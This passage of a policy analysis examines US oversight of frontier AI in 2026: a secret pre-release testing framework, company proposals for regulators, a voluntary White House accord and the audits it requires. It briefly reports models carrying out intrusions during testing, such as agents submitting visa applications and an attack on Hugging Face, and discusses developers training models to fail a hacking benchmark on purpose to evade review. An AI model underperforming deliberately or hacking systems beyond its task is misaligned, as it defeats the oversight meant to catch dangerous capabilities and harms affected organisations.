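CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose whether a review had taken place or what the results were. OpenAI's participation is public because Altman volunteered that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. He called the process "productive".

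Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complains on the group's behalf that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

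The science office soon released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the text of the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and anything identifying the legal authority for the two schemes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month. But on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied for all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages.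 Bot Mutiny, a small news site, examined the index that came with the reply.

The framework, dated 31 July, and the draft order, dated 24 May, are each seven pages long. The other 28 records are messages from 25 June to 17 September in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, so officials were approving users more than a month before the framework was finished. The government says it is withholding the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose partners from among their customers and officials approve them.

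The government withheld the framework itself partly under the national security exemption, which covers properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The remark may have been careless, or somebody may have classified the document afterwards. As of 6 November 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

Congress may get the text before the plaintiffs do. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. The exemptions in the records law don't apply to Congress, though the president could resist a subpoena on other grounds.

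### How others received the order

The industry got most of what it had asked for in May, and OpenAI has praised the reviews. Anthropic's draft bill suggests that it is less satisfied, at least with the power to shut down a model without involving a judge.

The views of the NSA and CISA are harder to establish. The National Cyber Director's office has defended the secrecy in the lawsuit, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security.

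Republicans in Congress presented the order as restrained. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described an "early look" at powerful models and stressed that no mandatory licensing would follow. Some conservatives still thought the order went too far. Blaze Media argued that a 30-day pause gives China time to steal American technology and catch up. The theft argument is weak, since a company has to guard a finished model whether or not the government reviews it, and a foreign rival can learn more from a model once it is publicly sold. The company would lose a month of revenue and user feedback, which matters, but erasing a substantial lead would take many such months.

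Democrats and civil liberties groups objected mainly to the secrecy. Several senators and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar accusing Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe from the dangers of AI".

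The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might not be enough to find the risks. It also warned that government systems holding details of many companies' models would attract spies and thieves. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a great deal to Britain because UK AISI depends on American developers for early access. By late September the White House was supporting corporate "self-policing" through a voluntary accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

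### What the government could publish

The government has a strong case for classifying the benchmark, because developers can train for a test if they know its questions. Scale AI hides the questions in DualChem for this reason. Under the executive order, developers have an incentive to do badly, because a model that scores below the threshold avoids review. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them without losing the rest of its hacking skill. The published tasks might also be useful to attackers.

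The case for withholding the framework is much weaker than the case for withholding the benchmark. The order describes only the benchmark as classified, and the framework's seven pages could hardly contain a serious set of hacking tasks. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a reason to train for the test, so secrecy mostly keeps it from customers, researchers, smaller competitors and the public. Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

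De Mooy thinks the government should also publish thresholds. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and compares it to the control of other technologies with military uses. For decades, export rules have set public thresholds for encryption key length and processor performance, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. A company could therefore work out in advance whether a rule applied to it.

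Hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, because a model's score depends on its token budget and the number of attempts it gets. De Mooy suggests a simple public screen, based on computing power or broad capabilities, followed by secret tests. She acknowledges that a computing-power threshold could miss a model made more capable by further training that uses little computing power.

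Companies might aim to score just below a published threshold. This would be a problem if they lowered a model's score without reducing its hacking ability, but secret test tasks would help catch that. If a company really did make its model worse at hacking to avoid review, the threshold would have done some good.

Publishing the procedures would carry the least risk. De Mooy wants a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific law. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government has reviewed and with what outcome. An attacker gains nothing from knowing these things. The names of trusted partners are more sensitive, because thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to work out where to look for it. Publishing the criteria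 for choosing partners would not give thieves that information.

Semafor defends the secrecy differently. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework mainly gives the government an early look at upcoming models, which could help its own offensive cyber operations. That would justify keeping the findings secret. It also makes published time limits more important, because the NSA helps run the review and would benefit from having a model while others wait.

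The Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes in October. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

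The first repair would add a step to a review that may last only 30 days, but the centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and government contracts, and they take no money from AI developers. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting a decision that the department's leaders wanted. The second repair would take little effort and would answer one of the main complaints about the scheme.

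## What the AI companies proposed: a federal agency or an industry standards body

Anthropic asked the Trump administration to expand government testing in March 2025, fifteen months before the executive order. By September 2026 the heads of several leading developers said they wanted an outside check on their models, but they disagreed about who should run it and whether it should be able to stop a release.

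### Anthropic's advice in 2025

When the White House invited suggestions for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) made four recommendations about testing. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and build on its voluntary agreements. NIST would develop a protocol for testing powerful models systematically, and would work with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security to develop national security evaluations. The government would also need classified computing facilities for the tests, and staff who understood both AI and national security.

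As evidence, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. The company had also tested R1, a free model from China's DeepSeek, and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner was clearly malicious. Anthropic didn't think R1 was capable enough to be a direct danger, but a more capable model might one day appear online in the same way, and officials would need to assess it quickly.

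The letter did not ask for compulsory tests. Anthropic said developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. This order is sensible, but a government with little testing capacity will find little evidence, and so will have no reason to require tests.

Anthropic made six recommendations, including testing, and presented them all as ways to keep America ahead, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025). When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and said many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission.

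### Amodei's aviation agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Mythos Preview had made the risks clear enough for binding rules. Until then the company had mainly supported transparency laws, such as California's, because detailed rules written too early might miss the real dangers. Amodei says Anthropic had seen this problem with its own safety policy. He writes that when a list of requirements is rigid, the ones that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort.

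He wants compulsory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He compares this system to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

An airline can't put a new type of airliner into service until the FAA has certified the design. The manufacturer has to show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that it meets published safety standards. The agency also approves the factory and each finished aircraft, and it can ground a fleet if a fault appears later. It authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators criticised how this delegation had worked at Boeing, because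 the agency hadn't fully understood a new flight-control system. So a federal agency with strong powers can still depend too much on the companies it regulates.

The analogy also has technical problems. Aviation engineers agree that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Nobody can calculate such a figure for the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. Certifying a new airliner also takes years. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, says in Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type, but no agency can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Amodei accepts that the comparison may not last, because he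 thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like weaponizable nuclear material than aircraft and would then need stricter rules.

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for the four risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report critical incidents within 15 days.

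Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports and the most capable models, then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic worries that companies would shop around for the most lenient evaluator, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A shared industry fund could pay the evaluators so that none would depend financially on the company it was examining.

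The framework is much more cautious about stopping a model than the comparison with the FAA suggests. It lists possible powers and limits for legislators to consider. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One suggested limit would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Another would require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with a faster process for emergencies. The framework does not require a developer to get a certificate before each release, so it falls short of licensing.

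Those limits became directly relevant to Anthropic two days after the essay appeared, when the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 under export-control law without going to court.

OpenAI published its federal blueprint eight days before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a release. It adds that most of what the plan needs, including threshold definitions and organisations able to do the assessments, doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. The same is true of Anthropic's plan, in which the company acknowledges that a mature independent evaluation industry does not yet exist.

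### Hassabis's industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a different plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. The United States would set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry, which would develop tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before release in the American market.

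The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later create its own and keep them secret. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

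Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He hoped the body would be working "before year-end". He expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. The prestige might appeal to a new company looking for customers, but Google and OpenAI have little need for it.

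Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects their records, and can fine or expel them. Its fees and fines pay for its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rules, and can overturn its penalties. FINRA has power over its members because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a firm that it expels generally loses that business.

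A voluntary AI body would have no such power over its members. It would gain that power in Hassabis's later stage, when a company that failed the test would lose access to the American market, but his framework names no law that would create this requirement. Congress would probably have to pass one. Even then, a private body might not be able to refuse a model on its own. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because of doubts about how much government power a private organisation may exercise. An AI body would probably need a federal agency to review its refusals in the same way.

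The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. No single brokerage matters much to FINRA's budget, but if five AI companies paid equal shares, any one of them could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving, at least while membership was voluntary. FINRA's work is also easier because it mostly checks whether firms have followed rules about conduct that everyone understands, and doesn't have to predict what a new kind of product can do.

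When fully developed, Hassabis's plan would be stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because models would have to pass a test before release. That requirement is licensing, even if a private body runs the test. The agency Anthropic proposed would mostly act after a violation.

Both companies recognise that the tests are immature. Hassabis would keep the whole scheme voluntary until the tests had proved reliable, while Anthropic would require testing immediately and leave the powers to block models open to debate. Anthropic's approach seems better on this point, because a rule that companies must give evaluators access and publish the results doesn't need a pass mark, and the results would help evaluators improve the tests. A pass mark would need a reliable test, since a bad one would keep useful models off the market or let dangerous ones through.

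### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

Hassabis had briefed the administration for months and told Axios that the response was "very positive". TechCentral reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably within a day or so, although Musk called the plan only a good starting point for discussion. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the government could soon agree on something like FINRA.

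The fullest account of the White House's role is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information. White House officials drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new controls. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

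Meanwhile, Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for a US regulatory body, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This request was separate from OpenAI's later proposal for international standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. OpenAI's two positions are compatible if the private body is a stopgap until Congress acts, though a private body that seemed to be working would also give Congress an excuse to wait.

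The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors, and work out what the companies' existing safety promises mean in practice. The planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself. Some of them thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted the group to supplement CAISI's work. In 2025 Anthropic had asked the government to build that testing capacity.

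The proposed leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI. Krishnan would be a surprising choice to run a regulator, because he had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

Without a federal supervisor, the Authority would lack what most distinguishes FINRA from a trade association. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had said what powers the Authority would have to enforce its standards. The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group they founded with Microsoft. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information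 that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to address public worry.

The lack of supervision also creates a legal risk. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a coordinated slowdown would be an obvious target. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's supervision protected the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust claims, but a purely private AI body would have no comparable supervisor. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google alleging that they agreed to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Amodei has said that the companies need a narrow government waiver to coordinate on safety.

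The companies had not announced the Authority's launch by early December 2026. Bills in Congress that would require audits and testing before release had not become law, according to Tam, in *United States*. On 3 December the White House said that all three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month under a separate voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates. Unless the Authority starts very soon, its founders will choose their auditors before it can certify any.

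### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei made another proposal in a 12 September essay arguing that the industry should slow down. The proposal's first step was to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. A bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies.

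An evaluator embedded in a company can see things that a test shortly before release would miss. The intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved models under test, so a review 30 days before release could have come too late to prevent them. An embedded evaluator could check the design of a risky experiment beforehand and read the records afterwards. The evaluator would also see models that the company uses for its own research and may never release.

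The value of this arrangement will depend on terms that a company can set itself. The company might choose a sympathetic evaluator, restrict what the evaluator may publish, or end the arrangement after a critical report. Anthropic's June framework suggests a good standard for such contracts: protect confidential information, but otherwise leave evaluators generally free to publish their concerns, including those about the company's conduct. Employee-like access alone doesn't give anyone that freedom. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work.

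### The argument about capture

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. Some critics of the AI companies' proposals expect a captured regulator to set rules too weak to restrain the leading developers, while others expect rules so burdensome that smaller competitors can't keep up.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is in the first group. According to TechCentral, he believes international standards bodies in finance have worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. He warned that a process limited to the companies would let governments "appear to be doing something". In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) also draws on finance to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Robinson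 likewise says that self-policing is no substitute for "hard law".

Hassabis's main answer is the independent majority on the board. This would help, but it may be hard to find enough independent people who understand frontier models. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser to the Standards Authority, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. He may be an excellent adviser, but few people would call him independent of OpenAI. Anthropic's pooled funding and random assignment would do more to protect evaluators, because they don't rely on finding people without connections to the industry. Someone other than the companies would have to manage the fund and make the assignments.

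*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would allow private evaluators only if the government approved them and kept the power to act when they failed. The paper and Anthropic would both let federal law override state laws only where Congress had created a strong regime. That condition matters for the argument about regulatory capture, because a company that wanted weak rules would have much to gain from a weak federal law that overrode stricter state ones.

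Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He would instead enforce existing laws strictly. Zuckerberg also rejects common standards and says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

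The thresholds address part of this objection. Anthropic's framework would apply to a start-up only if it was training very large models and earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Hassabis's plan exempts every model below the frontier. Companies about to cross a threshold have the most reason to worry, because they would face new costs just as they began to compete with the leaders. Under Hassabis's plan, a body funded by those leaders would also set the threshold. A public agency could set it instead, as Anthropic proposes for its annual review of the criteria.

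Existing law is a weak alternative for the most serious dangers. A court can make a company compensate customers it has deceived, but it can do little after a biological attack. Meta's position would also leave companies with commercial reasons to release models early. Zuckerberg and Ferguson have a point about less serious harms, where ordinary liability may work well enough and the burden of new rules could outweigh the harm they prevent.

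Politicians could also capture the process. The FINRA design is meant to keep them from controlling the tests, but TechCentral notes that Hassabis's body would leave the government's export-control powers untouched. Officials could still use them to shut down a model that had passed every test. Anthropic's court requirement would address this more directly, provided Congress also applied it to those existing powers.

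### Open models and Chinese developers

Hassabis would test open models as well as closed ones. His framework doesn't specify whether a downloadable model would face the required test with its safeguards on or off. Testing with safeguards on would mean little, because users can remove them. But a highly capable open model might never pass with them off, in which case the rule would effectively ban its open release. Supporters of open models would have good reason to object, since these models let researchers and small companies work without a large developer's permission.

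The Standards Authority would avoid the problem at first by leaving Meta and most open-model developers out of its first round of assessments. Some people in the industry still fear that it would become a barrier to open-model developers, who might have little say in writing the standards. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models might have the dangerous cyber abilities that exist today, and much more serious biological and nuclear ones. If he is right, leaving these developers out would mean that the Authority starts with companies that already cooperate and misses some of the models that worry him most.

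He would apply the same tests to Chinese models but, as TechCentral observes, doesn't explain how an American body would make a Chinese developer submit to them. The requirement to pass would give the body some influence over any developer that wanted American customers. Congress could also forbid American cloud companies to offer models that hadn't passed. Neither measure would stop someone from downloading a model's files from a server abroad. TechCentral quotes Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, who argues that broad access makes people safer than technological barriers do. Tang has released his latest model openly.

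The United States can still test a Chinese model after its release, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3, and warn people about what it can do. Amodei would try to influence developers earlier. He wants democracies to coordinate their safety rules, share advanced chips with one another and deny them to countries outside the group. Those countries could join later if they met the group's standards. This might eventually give China a reason to accept testing, but denying it chips also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own.

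## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

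### The four commitments

The text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Zuckerberg had argued the same thing against common standards, so he gave up little by signing. Each company makes four commitments:

1. It will use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and says the controls must keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
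2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The language about hacking reflects intrusions that models carried out while being tested over the summer. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were already planning to do through their Standards Authority.

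The accord says little about testing. Monitoring a model's capabilities will involve tests of some kind, but companies don't have to finish any before a release, and the accord sets no threshold above which they must hold a model back. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord doesn't say what a board committee must do about a serious finding. The committee could read the auditor's report and let the release go ahead. The companies also don't promise to tell anyone outside about an incident. The omission is surprising so soon after the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had to discover the attack itself.

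### A "morally binding" promise

No agency supervises the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the president praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If he is right, the external auditors will also have difficulty examining them.

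The promise could still have some legal effect. Federal law forbids companies to deceive customers or investors, so a company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit could face legal action. But that law applies only to statements specific enough to be false. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", as the accord describes them, and a company could openly abandon the accord without deceiving anyone.

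The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start. Trump still opposes federal legislation.

### The task force under Jay Clayton

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, in a post reproduced in AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Defense Department chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired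 the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and AFP notes that he has no background in the technology industry.

Under its charter, the group is to address threats from AI while preventing overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities, examine existing laws and recommend what the government should do. If counted from the announcement, that period ends on 1 February 2027.

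The group adopted the charter at its first meeting, in the week of 12 October. It also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last could include loss of control, although a narrow reading would cover only who pays when an agent does damage.

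Clayton and Kupor soon talked about going further than the accord. Kupor said on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done their work. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Kupor suggested auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance. Officials would need technical staff to do this. CAISI has such staff, but its management was unstable.

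Five days later Clayton said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if the product acted autonomously. To explain why the group was considering mandatory incident reports, he cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. MeriTalk quotes Clayton as saying that officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems. A reporting rule would fill the accord's most obvious gap, though a president probably couldn't impose a general one without a statute.

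El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing published by 5 October that gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. After the first meeting, however, Clayton said the group had set out a "protocol and path" for making sure that companies carried out the accord. A separate Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, will work with Clayton's group. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, which would not include a developer that was merely careless.

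### The deadlines of December and January

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the 4 December issue of the newsletter Transformer, reported that the Force had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The date comes from a statement the White House issued on 3 December, after officials met the six signatories. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended in its place. The statement, as quoted by CNA, describes the dates as commitments by the companies.

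By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord, a weaker promise than the others.

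Under the quoted wording, a signed contract would count as hiring an auditor, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything and the contract covered only a small part of the company's work. The auditor's job is also unclear. Monitoring model safety suggests continuous attention to the models, whereas the accord calls for assessments of whether the company's controls work.

Another difficulty is that the minimum standards may arrive a month after the auditor who needs them to assess a company. The Force's recommendations are due on 1 February, one day after the standards and the board meetings. If it meets that deadline, the Force will have to advise the president on whether voluntary audits are enough before anyone has completed a serious one under the accord.

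### What an audit finds and what a test finds

UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview showed that the model could take over a simulated network, but it could not show whether Anthropic's staff would notice the model doing this to a real network, or whether anyone had the authority to switch the model off. An auditor can find this out, usually by starting from the company's written rules, collecting evidence over months and checking a sample of cases. The auditor can check whether the test network really had no route to the internet, whether somebody read each alert, and whether the company fixed the fault before it restarted the experiment.

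The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates what an audit might catch. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier and that the company had ignored them. Before the attack, an auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff might have found those warnings, which no amount of testing the model alone would have revealed.

A company can pass an audit by following its own rules even if those rules are inadequate. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own published safety framework, and does not evaluate the model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards. A developer that promises little will pass easily. The center quotes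 a framework in which a company says it "may also solicit external expert input", a promise that the company can't break. In a capability test, evaluators will see that a model can complete a 32-step attack whether or not the company's framework mentions such attacks.

An accounting firm can confirm that a company tested its model on chemical weapons questions and recorded the results, but without the government's classified knowledge it probably can't judge whether the model's answers would work.

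The accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", so it could pick a firm that checks procedures or one that tests models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that credible assurance needs both kinds of expertise. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, but her point doesn't depend on that. She welcomes a joint product from the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and the company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing is frequent for an ordinary audit, but it could miss a generation of models if new ones arrive within weeks, as the former OpenAI safety leader David Robinson says.

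Both kinds of examiner need access. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure says auditors need to know what data went into a model, how the model changed and what it did once in use. The accord does not promise auditors any of this information.

### Responsibility without a slowdown

The administration wants companies to answer for their products without a general slowdown. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Clayton says that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, and he rejects a pause because other countries would continue. Kupor agrees that slowing down at home would not stop adversaries.

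This position is coherent, and a requirement to have working controls may stay useful longer than a detailed technical rule. But the position relies heavily on liability law, which is unsettled. OpenAI faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Until courts decide such cases, Clayton's statement that companies are responsible is policy rather than settled law.

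Clayton's comparisons also support more regulation than he has proposed. He says the government promoted both aviation and safety, but it did so with compulsory certification. He also mentions finance, where regulators and firms worked out risk models together. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme in which the five largest American investment banks used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. By September 2008 one of the banks had gone bankrupt and two had sold themselves to avoid collapse. The SEC's chairman ended the programme and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

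Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, draws the same conclusion about AI. Duball quotes him as saying that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Auditors chosen and paid by the audited

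The National Law Review argues that a company-selected auditor can do a meaningful review, but only with safeguards that the accord lacks. The accord doesn't specify auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or require companies to publish the reports. Desai warns that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope, and receive a favorable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would stop careless competitors from undercutting auditors who do the work properly. Both writers would gain business from stricter rules, but they also know how clients press for a cheaper audit.

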